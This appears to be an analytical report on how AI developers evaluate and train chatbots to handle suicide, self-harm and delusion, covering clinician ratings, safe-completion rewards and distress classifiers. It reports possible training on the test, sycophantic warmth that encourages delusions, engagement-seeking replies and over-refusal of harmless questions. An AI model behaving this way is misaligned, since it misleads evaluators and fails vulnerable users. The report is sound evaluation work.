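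The choice of test conversations probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI built the automated tests from its existing models' failures, so the August GPT-5 may have scored unusually low on them, and GPT-4o might have done better on the same conversations. The suicide results fit this explanation. Suicide and self-harm showed the smallest gain on the automated tests but the largest in the clinicians' ratings. OpenAI had trained its models in this area since early 2023, and the August model already complied in 77% of the automated test's conversations about it, which left less room to improve. GPT-4o's score on the automated tests, or the clinicians' ratings of the August model, would have settled much of this, but OpenAI released neither.

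The automated grader and the clinicians also applied different standards. The grader checked responses against OpenAI's taxonomies, which the model had also learned from. Clinicians were asked whether a response was desirable, so they could object to things that no rule mentions. For instance, the sample answer to the man frightened by aircraft may well comply with every rule, but its several headed parts, five-step calming exercise and two bulleted lists may be too much for someone in a panic.

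*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* suggests a harsher explanation, that the jump from 27 to 92% "sounds suspiciously like overfitting or training on the test", given how much smaller the other gains were. Overfitting means learning the peculiarities of a test without the general skill behind it. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the test conversations out of training, so outsiders can't rule this out. But the clinicians' ratings and the production estimates also improved, which would be unlikely if the model had only memorised a test. So the gain was probably real, but considerably smaller than 89%.

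The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence OpenAI published on the quality of the responses, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 1,814 responses in the three samples came from each model, or what share of GPT-4o's the clinicians objected to. Suppose half of the 677 mental health responses came from each model. If the clinicians objected to 50% of GPT-4o's, a 39% fall would leave about 30%, and chance would almost never produce so large a difference. If they objected to only 10%, the fall would leave 6%, which could plausibly be due to chance. The higher rate is more likely because the conversations were hard. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the raters knew which model had written each response. They belonged to the same network as the people who wrote the ideal responses, so they might have favoured responses written in a style they recognised.

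GPT-4o was also a weak baseline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that even the version OpenAI restored after the April rollback was among those Altman had called too sycophantic. They also report that researchers at Stanford and MIT judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. This supports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 is safer, but not the size of the improvement OpenAI reported.

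### How far clinicians agree

When OpenAI's experts judged the same response, they agreed on whether it was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If two raters each approved 70% of responses at random, they would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Agreement of 74% would then be only 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

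Inconsistent ratings also make improvements look smaller. Two raters who each misjudge 15% of responses at random will agree about 74.5% of the time, near the middle of OpenAI's range. If a model's true failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%, these raters would report a fall from 66% to 21%, a cut of just under 70%. Their mistakes would add false failures to the better model's count and hide real failures in the worse model's. Careless or uncertain rating could therefore explain part of why the clinicians' figures are lower, but far from all of the difference.

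Agreement of 71 to 77% is ordinary in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good or bad responses and disagreed about borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller case histories might therefore help raters agree slightly more often. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their grades.

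In mental health, personal differences seem to matter more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 responses from four chatbots on eight factors. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when the scores barely reflect differences between the responses. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. Some consistently scored higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

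In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by different views of good care. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third gave weight to the user's culture. For the woman who writes late at night that her family would be better off without her, a safety-first psychiatrist might want the chatbot to open with a direct question about suicide and a crisis line, while one more worried that she would stop talking might want it to listen first. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that neither psychiatrist would defend, and that training on it could make a model's behaviour incoherent. With only three raters, one unusual psychiatrist could have lowered the figures a lot, and a five-point scale leaves more room to differ than OpenAI's choice between desirable and undesirable. Still, the study gives strong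 reason not to treat clinicians' approval as a fixed standard.

More specific criteria seem to make ratings more consistent. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes criteria that researchers wrote with psychologists and psychiatrists for judging responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Human raters applied them with substantial agreement, and an LLM judge matched the human consensus well enough for the researchers to call it potentially viable. But the raters were not clinical experts, and the prompts did not come from real patients. OpenAI's taxonomies may bring similar consistency to its automated grading. However, people can agree that a response follows a rule and still disagree about whether the rule is good for patients, and grading with a detailed taxonomy adopts its writers' view on that question.

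### What compliance doesn't measure

None of OpenAI's three measurements tracked what users did after reading the response. If the man with the number plates got a kind, honest answer, felt insulted and took his theory to another chatbot that agreed with him, OpenAI's figures would still record a success. WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) says that the company designed its own benchmarks, and that better answers don't show whether people in crisis will seek help sooner. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told the magazine that "hopefully" many more of them would reach professional help. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* adds that the new behaviour often begins only after some of the damage has happened. If a model changes its responses only when a user shows clear signs of delusion, it may already have spent weeks encouraging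 the ideas that led to the delusion.

The update may also have made the model slightly less accurate. OpenAI's addendum reports that on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, correct answers fell from 46 to 44% and hallucinations, meaning confident false answers, rose from 49 to 52%. Chance could explain the drop in accuracy but is less likely to explain the rise in hallucinations. Both changes are in the direction the Oxford experiment would predict for a model trained to be more supportive, though they are smaller than the effect it found on general knowledge. OpenAI offers no explanation and had no comparison model trained without the clinicians' material. It evidently changed other things too, because the October model also did better on unrelated tests, such as those for sexual content and threats. SimpleQA contains no distressed users, so it can't show whether the model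 became worse at correcting false beliefs in sensitive conversations.

The addendum reports no test of over-refusal, so it doesn't show whether the new model had begun to refer users expressing ordinary sadness to crisis lines or to treat sleeplessness from travel as a sign of mania.

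## Safe-completion training: judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI changed how it trained its models to handle risky requests with GPT-5, which it released two months before the clinicians' update. It had previously trained them to recognize when to refuse. Safe-completion training instead rates the answer for both safety and helpfulness, so a careful partial answer can score higher than a refusal. OpenAI used it in every GPT-5 model, including the fast one that handled most ChatGPT conversations.

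### Where refusal training fails

In refusal training, the developer decides which requests a model should answer and which it should decline, then rewards the model for choosing correctly. This works well for openly malicious requests but badly when people with very different motives use the same words.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the new method, gives the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which was trained using refusal training, answered it in full. When asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording, o3 replied only that it couldn't help.

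Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether people who die by suicide suffer. The person might be a student writing an essay, a widow whose husband died that way last month, or a man considering suicide. Answering everyone in full may remove one of the man's last reasons to hesitate, but refusing everyone leaves the widow without comfort and the man without help.

Older chatbots made both kinds of mistake. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* describes a study in which ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78% of the time, but tended to avoid answering low-risk ones, such as where someone with suicidal thoughts could find good resources online.

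A flat refusal may itself cause distress. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) compare it to a therapist ending treatment without warning, and argue that a refusal can leave people feeling rejected and less willing to seek help. They present this as a hypothesis, based on counselling theory and users' accounts, and offer no new data.

Even before GPT-5, OpenAI had trained its models, since early 2023, to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language instead of a flat refusal. Safe completion was therefore a smaller change for conversations about suicide than for questions about explosives.

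### How the training works

The method builds on deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI technique that teaches a reasoning model to consult written safety rules before it answers. In the supervised stage, researchers give a model a request along with the rules for that type of request. They record its reasoning and answer, and use an LLM judge to discard unsafe examples. They then train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, so it learns to apply the rules from memory.

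Under deliberative alignment, the attached instructions told the model to comply or refuse. For safe completion, researchers teach it to choose between three responses:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance but leaves out details that could help someone do harm;
- a refusal with redirection, which briefly explains why the model can't help and suggests alternatives.

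In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes its own responses and learns from their scores. One scoring model rates safety (s) from 0, for a severe or definite violation of the rules, to 1, for full compliance. Another rates helpfulness (h) from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's wellbeing and goals with clear explanations and safe alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores:

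r = h × s

Here are some invented scores for the question about suffering:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with detailed comparisons | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General answer that leaves out the details, acknowledges how painful the question may be and asks whether the user is safe | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.665 |

Training would push the model strongly towards the partial answer. Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a response that does very badly on one earns little reward, however well it does on the other. The flat refusal would pass OpenAI's "not_unsafe" release test, but it earns almost nothing here. However, if the scoring model missed the danger and gave the full answer a safety score of 0.8, that answer's reward would rise to 0.72 and training would favour it.

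OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illegal activity. Its models had previously refused anything that looked like a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Under the new rules, a model judges whether its answer would make harm materially easier, so it may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. But if a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse and disengage, even if the information he wants would otherwise be allowed. Disengaging would be the wrong response to someone who says he wants to die, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids changing the subject in that situation. OpenAI therefore needs different rules when it applies safe completion to sensitive conversations.

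### OpenAI's experiments

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model resembling OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in design, training data and general ability, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method.

The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic and generated four responses to each. A reasoning model classified the apparent intent behind each prompt as benign, malicious or unclear ("dual-use"). LLM judges marked each response as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policies, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

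In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on other prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could gain a full point by adding a few sentences of explanation. The judges gave a flat refusal 1 and a reply that offered only safety education 2. GPT-5 Thinking was also more helpful than o3, and its share of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

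The researchers also had human reviewers compare pairs of responses to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illegal activity. Three to five people judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's policies or knowing which model wrote which response.

| Human rating | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe completion (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
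| Comparisons in which the response was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Safe completion also made the remaining failures less serious. The share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower in the controlled experiment, and GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's. On 620 separate prompts related to dangerous biology, LLM judges rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A reward that penalises severe violations more than minor ones would be expected to have this effect.

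The human ratings are reassuring because the reviewers used their own judgement, whereas the LLM judges applied OpenAI's policies. But these experiments did not test GPT-5's fast model, whose results were more mixed. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI credited safe completions with making the fast model safer than GPT-4o on requests about illegal activity. However, the fast model did worse than GPT-4o in several areas, with statistically significant declines on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content.

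### The harms OpenAI tested

Of the 9,000 prompts, 67% involved illegal activity, 14% hateful content, 10% "sensitive information" (such as personal data, political manipulation and defamation) and 9% erotic content. The paper has no category for suicide, self-harm, delusions or emotional reliance, so its results can't show that safe completion works in sensitive conversations.

There is some reason to expect safe-completion training to help with questions about suicide because, as with explosives, a model can leave out details that could make harm easier and still offer something useful. The widow and the suicidal man could both get a kind, general answer, even if the model can't tell which of them is asking. If earlier messages show who is asking, the model can use them to decide how much is safe to say.

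Unlike dangerous instructions, harmful warmth often contains no forbidden information. When a man who hasn't slept for two nights says he is invincible, a chatbot can make things worse by sounding fascinated. If the safety rules cover only dangerous instructions, an enthusiastic reply and an honest one both score 1 for safety, so the reward depends only on helpfulness. If the scoring model gave the enthusiastic reply 0.8 for helpfulness and the honest one 0.6, training would make the chatbot more likely to encourage him.

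The formula can handle this case if the developer writes better rules. If the rules count reinforcing a delusion as a violation, and the enthusiastic reply scores 0.2 for safety, its reward falls to 0.16, well below the honest reply's. A helpfulness score that gave proper weight to the man's wellbeing would also favour the honest reply. But someone has to define harmful replies, and the scoring model has to detect them even when they sound kind.

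GPT-5's early results suggest that safe-completion training did not solve this by itself. The August model had this training, but on OpenAI's automated tests it complied far less often in mental health conversations (27%) than in those about suicide and self-harm (77%). The two sets may not be equally difficult, but the gap is consistent with a method that works better where the developer already has clear rules. The gap closed after the retraining with clinicians. OpenAI also used a separate reward signal against sycophancy, which suggests that the company did not expect safe completions to deal with flattery.

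### Later tests on self-harm and mental health

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, argued in October 2025 that safe completion prevents unsafe answers less effectively than refusal did, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the group sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. It judged 63 of GPT-5's responses harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's.

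The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If the responses were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides its safety training. The group's more worrying observation is that when GPT-5 failed, it often placed warnings right beside the risky content. Safe completion might fail this way if warnings raised the safety score too much.

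GPT-5 also encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of its responses, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The group accused OpenAI of trading safety for user retention. Some of these invitations may have been offers of safer help, which safe-completion training rewards, but offering to continue a dangerous conversation is harmful.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether models matched their answers to the level of risk. They took 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had already rated for risk, asked GPT-5 and two successors each question 100 times, and had an LLM judge record whether the model answered directly. They also tested Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work.

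| Risk of the question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.3% |
| Medium | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| High | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 responded as one would want at both extremes of risk. Its successors answered high-risk questions directly much more often, which is harder to defend. But direct answers are not always harmful. One medium-risk question, for example, comes from a person with suicidal thoughts asking for advice, who deserves an answer. The judge recorded whether a response was direct, so these figures don't distinguish a careful partial answer from a careless full one. Ash avoided the dangerous questions but also nearly all the harmless ones. Stamatis and colleagues tested the GPT models outside the ChatGPT app, so the results don't reflect the app's additional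 safeguards.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training for conversations about suicide, self-harm and harm to others, which builds on safe completion. The company reported that safe responses became more common in its own tests, but it had also improved how the model used earlier context, and the results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

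*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), an experiment outside OpenAI, shows how supportive answers can become formulaic. It tested two ways of getting Qwen 3.5 27B, a publicly available model, to write refusals that combine a gentle "no" with a coping step, a referral and a hopeful closing. One way, giving the model written instructions, raised an LLM judge's quality score from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100 on 500 prompts about suicide and four other risks. The gain is partly unsurprising, because the judge checked for referrals and psychological techniques that the model had been told to include.

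The researchers then trained the model on 7,019 examples, which reused 14 handwritten responses. It learned to refuse and refer people to help almost every time, but its answers became less relevant to users' messages. The woman who writes late at night that her family would be better off without her might get a breathing exercise and a helpline, with no mention of her family. OpenAI's reward could discourage such answers if its helpfulness score rewards relevance, but it would encourage them if the scoring model rates answers too highly for including a referral.

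Users may not see much difference between a safe completion and a refusal. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) count a safe completion as a refusal too if it redirects the conversation and fails to meet the user's reasonable expectations. They showed examples of refusals, taken mostly from complaints online and in the news, to 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health workers. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), the users rated the refusals 3.64 on average and the professionals 4.07. Both figures are close to neutral, and the survey was small. Still, a grieving son who wants to talk about his father's suicide may feel turned away by a polite list of helplines, even if OpenAI's scoring model gives it a high score for helpfulness.

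## Detecting distress within and across conversations

Training a chatbot to respond well to suicidal users does little good if it doesn't recognise them. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to notice distress while writing a reply. Both companies also run separate models, called classifiers, that check conversations for signs of danger. Few users are in danger in any given week, so even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can flag far more people who are safe than people who are in danger.

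### What a classifier takes in and puts out

A distress classifier reads a single message, a stretch of conversation or a reply the chatbot has just written, and returns either a category, such as possible suicide risk, or a score. OpenAI's moderation tool for outside developers gives a continuous score for self-harm, while Google's Gemini gives categorical ratings, as Krishnan, Ahn and Kim explain in *Beyond the Flag* (2026). If the output is a score, the developer also has to set a threshold. If the woman's message that her family would be better off without her scores 0.6 out of 1, it would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

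Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are safe. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its automatic blocks had missed some content, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

Anthropic describes its classifier as a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai. It flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction about suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's written protocol also covers users who ask how to help someone else. When the classifier flags a conversation, the user sees a banner with helplines for their region, drawn from a network that covers more than 170 countries. Flagging this broadly does little harm because a novelist who gets the banner by mistake can ignore it.

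A flag can also have more intrusive consequences. In Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, a confirmed flag puts the chatbot's replies under closer monitoring for up to five turns, according to Stamatis and colleagues. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a plan to pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. ChatGPT can also alert a person the user has chosen in advance, NPR (2026) reports.

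### Few users at risk, many false flags

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group. The corresponding shares of all messages were 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.03%, though the 0.05% also includes messages with implicit signs of suicidal thinking.

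Although these percentages are small, Krishnan and colleagues estimate that more than 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate excludes users who only hint at suicide.

The following example is invented, but it uses OpenAI's rate. Among 1,000,000 users, 1,500 are at risk. A detector has 90% recall, so it finds 1,350 of them and misses 150. What happens to everyone else depends on how often it wrongly flags a safe user:

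| | 1% of safe users flagged | 0.1% of safe users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Safe users flagged | 9,985 | about 999 |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | about 12% | about 57% |

The general formula is:

precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of users at risk, r is recall and f is the share of safe users the detector flags. When p is very small, f affects precision far more than r does. Raising recall from 90% to 100% in the first column would increase precision only from about 12% to 13%.

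A helpline banner is still worth showing at 12% precision because it barely inconveniences a user who is not at risk. But if the same detector triggered automatic calls to the police or messages to relatives, nearly nine in ten would concern someone who was not at risk. A teenager whose parents received such a message might never confide in anyone again. Even at 57% precision, more than four in ten would be mistakes. Intrusive interventions therefore need a much stricter detector or human review. OpenAI has staff review flagged threats of violence for a similar reason, saying that automated systems can detect signals of concern without capturing intent or nuance.

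A classifier that checks every message needs an even lower false-flag rate. If it wrongly flags one safe message in a thousand, and a user sends 100 messages in a week, the chance of at least one false flag is almost 10%. This assumes that mistakes fall at random, but they probably cluster among people who write about grief, dark fiction or their work as nurses, so a few safe users would be flagged repeatedly.

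The same arithmetic affects the prevalence estimates. The detector in the first column would flag 1.13% of users, so counting flags would overstate the true share more than sevenfold. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly and that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It published no error rates for the system behind the estimates, so they are only rough indications of scale.

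Slingshot AI tries to get both high recall and high precision by checking messages twice. As Stamatis and colleagues describe it, a fast model first flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks each flag before the banner appears. If a second check like this kept 95% of the correct flags in the first column and removed 90% of the wrong ones, precision would rise from 12% to about 56%, but the system would miss another 67 people at risk. The gain would be smaller if both models misjudged the same messages.

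A detector's flags are also more often right when a larger share of users is at risk. If 4% of users were at risk, as might be true of a mental health app, 79% of the same detector's flags would be right, rather than 12%. Good results from such an app therefore don't carry over to a general chatbot like ChatGPT.

### Published accuracy figures

Anthropic publishes no precision or recall for its suicide and self-harm classifier. In its protocol, it says only that it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems. The percentages in its post on users' wellbeing measure how appropriately Claude responds, not whether the classifier detects the danger. The company has been more open about its classifier for nuclear risks. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that this classifier was 96% accurate in testing. A similar figure for suicide risk would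 not be very informative, because a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99.85% accurate if 0.15% of users were at risk.

The non-profit Partnership on AI (2026) complains that chatbot products detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. Most existing figures come from companies measuring their own detectors.

Of these tests, only Slingshot AI's used real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 Ash conversations from September and December 2025, from users who had agreed to share their data. An LLM judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's classifier had not. They found no cases of suicide risk where the user received no crisis resources, but they found three mentions of self-harm where neither the banner nor the chatbot offered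 any (0.38% of the conversations the judge flagged).

Three misses are so few that, allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be about 1%. A more serious weakness is that the psychologists saw only what the judge had flagged, so any veiled remark that both the judge and the classifier overlooked went uncounted. The researchers therefore call their figure a lower bound.

Verily, a life sciences company, compared its own crisis filter with two general-purpose ones in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025). The company tested all three on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described a crisis such as suicidal thinking, psychosis or abuse, and on 794 messages from a safety dataset published by NVIDIA. Clinicians had labelled both sets.

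| Filter | Crises found, simulated set | Safe messages flagged, simulated set | Crises found, NVIDIA set | Safe messages flagged, NVIDIA set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

Verily's filter did best overall, but all except one of the researchers work for Verily and hold shares in it. The simulated set was also easy, because about 91% of its crisis messages were explicit and its safe messages were about things like appointments, insurance and test results, which hardly resemble suicidal messages. On the NVIDIA set, which focused on suicide and self-harm, every filter wrongly flagged at least 10% of the safe messages.

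OpenAI's tool had low recall on the simulated set partly because it doesn't cover all the kinds of crisis that Verily included. OpenAI offers this tool to other developers, and the detectors inside ChatGPT may work differently.

Nelson and colleagues projected that if 2% of messages described a crisis, about 72% of the Verily filter's flags would be right. If only 0.15% did, and the filter's error rates stayed the same, about 16% would be right. They conclude that even the best filters will raise many false alarms, and that people need to check the alerts.

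A yes-or-no flag also doesn't show how urgent the danger is. Someone who wishes he didn't exist may need a sympathetic conversation and a plan for bad nights, while someone who has set a date for suicide needs help at once. Krishnan and colleagues collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide and had a psychiatrist rate each on a four-level scale, from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt or imminent danger. OpenAI's moderation tool separated the two higher levels from the two lower ones with an F1 score of 0.860 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Across all four levels, its average F1 score was only 0.395, because it assigned too many posts to the most severe level.

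The first score is weaker than it looks, since 65% of the posts were in the higher levels and a tool that put every post there would have scored 0.79. The researchers raised the four-level score to 0.562 by giving a general language model a psychiatrist's written definitions of each level. The same psychiatrist had labelled the posts, which may have inflated the score, although two colleagues who labelled 20 of the posts never differed from him by more than one level. All the posts came from a crisis forum, so the study can't show how often either method would flag ordinary conversations.

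Krishnan and colleagues point out that a California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods" and refer users to crisis services. Operators begin reporting annually to the state in July 2027.

### Outside tests of crisis detection

The chatbot itself also has to recognise a crisis, whether or not a classifier has flagged it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm in which clinicians had written the user's messages. A panel of three LLM judges checked the replies against clinicians' criteria for a good reply. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, weighted by importance. The best met 93.3%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick met 20.2%. These scores depend partly on style, because the clinicians disagreed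 about whether a reply had to name the user's distress or could show recognition of it in other ways.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, its reply still missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified, such as a particular crisis service. Most of these replies offered some way to reach another person, but 5.5% offered none. Rein and colleagues tested the models outside the consumer apps, which might have filled some of the gaps with a banner.

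A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, found that such banners can be erratic. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the banner sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases but not when users described specific plans to hurt themselves. Ashwin Ramaswamy, who led the study, told Medical Brief about one scripted patient, a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts. When the patient described only his symptoms, the banner appeared every time. When the researchers added normal laboratory results and left his words unchanged, it appeared in none of 16 attempts.

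One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but a change from always to never is hard to attribute to chance. The reassuring results may have lowered the classifier's estimate of the danger, or the extra text may have made the mention of suicide harder to detect. Either way, someone who pastes in a medical report before mentioning suicide could lose a safeguard that would appear to work in OpenAI's simpler tests.

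Claude did better in a March 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families. When testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude showed crisis resources and kept to them even if the testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. But the assessment found that Claude often misjudged whether to inform a user, listen or refer them elsewhere.

### Why slowly building risk escapes notice

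OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It did not say why. Anthropic, describing its own tests, suggests this happens because a model treats the earlier replies in a conversation as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

Anthropic's results show how much harder longer conversations are. The company tested Claude on single messages about suicide and self-harm, on simulated conversations, and on real conversations in which an older Claude model had written the earlier replies. The table gives the share of appropriate responses:

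| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Simulated conversations | Continuing older models' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The simulated conversations were longer than the single-message tests, and they also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Still, the single-message results alone would have made the three models look almost equally safe. Anthropic ran these tests itself, without the standing instructions that Claude receives on Claude.ai.

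Classifiers that read one message at a time miss slow-building risk because they can't add up weak signs. Suppose, in another invented example, that a certain kind of remark is three times as common among people at risk as among other users. One such remark raises the probability that a user is at risk from 0.15% to about 0.45%, which is far too low to act on. Four independent remarks raise it to about 11%, and six to about 52%. A system that kept count could respond at that point, but one that judged each remark alone would still estimate the risk at 0.45%.

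The signs may also be spread across separate chats. The woman who feels her family would be better off without her might ask in a new chat two days later how to find a home for her cat. Most people who ask this are moving house or have developed an allergy, so the question is worrying only in light of the earlier conversation.

### Safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a way to carry this context into later conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes what the company calls safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT may use a note in a later conversation only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. With such a note, it might answer the question about the cat and ask the woman how she has been since their last conversation. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include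 and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI says it keeps the notes "only for a limited time" but doesn't say how long.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully, within a conversation as well as between conversations. It tested the results on simulated high-risk cases, measuring how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Type of test | Improvement, suicide and self-harm | Improvement, harm to others |
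|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The post gives only relative gains, without starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the updated model still fails. But the 50% increase in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm means that at least a third of earlier responses fell short, since a rate above two-thirds can't rise by half without exceeding 100%.

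This result differs from OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. The two tests used different conversations and may have involved different models, so the figures don't contradict each other. The difference suggests that either the October test included few cases in which danger becomes clear only gradually, or later models had become worse at handling them.

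OpenAI also evaluated the notes more than 4,000 times. They scored 4.93 out of 5 on average for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, though the company doesn't say who or what did the scoring. The accuracy score matters more, because if a note recorded that a user planned to hurt himself when he had been describing a character in his novel, ChatGPT might treat him as suicidal in later conversations. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contained a trivial slip, or that five in six were perfect and the rest were badly wrong.

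In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses written with and without the summaries. This offers some reassurance that the summaries don't make ChatGPT needlessly cautious, but most everyday chats give the model no reason to use them. A more demanding test would follow people who had been through a crisis, or whom the system had wrongly flagged, to see whether ChatGPT became awkward with them during ordinary requests, such as help with a recipe.

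The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or emotional reliance, which also tend to grow over many conversations. OpenAI says it may later try similar methods in biology and cyber security, but doesn't mention delusions or reliance.

### The privacy objection

ChatGPT's safety system may carry information from one conversation to the next even when a user has turned off memory, including on the subjects they are most likely to want kept private. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that turning off memory or personalisation does not disable safety features that use limited context in rare, high-risk situations. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history or add to ChatGPT's memory, but according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the chatbot may still draw on earlier conversations during these chats for limited safety and security purposes.

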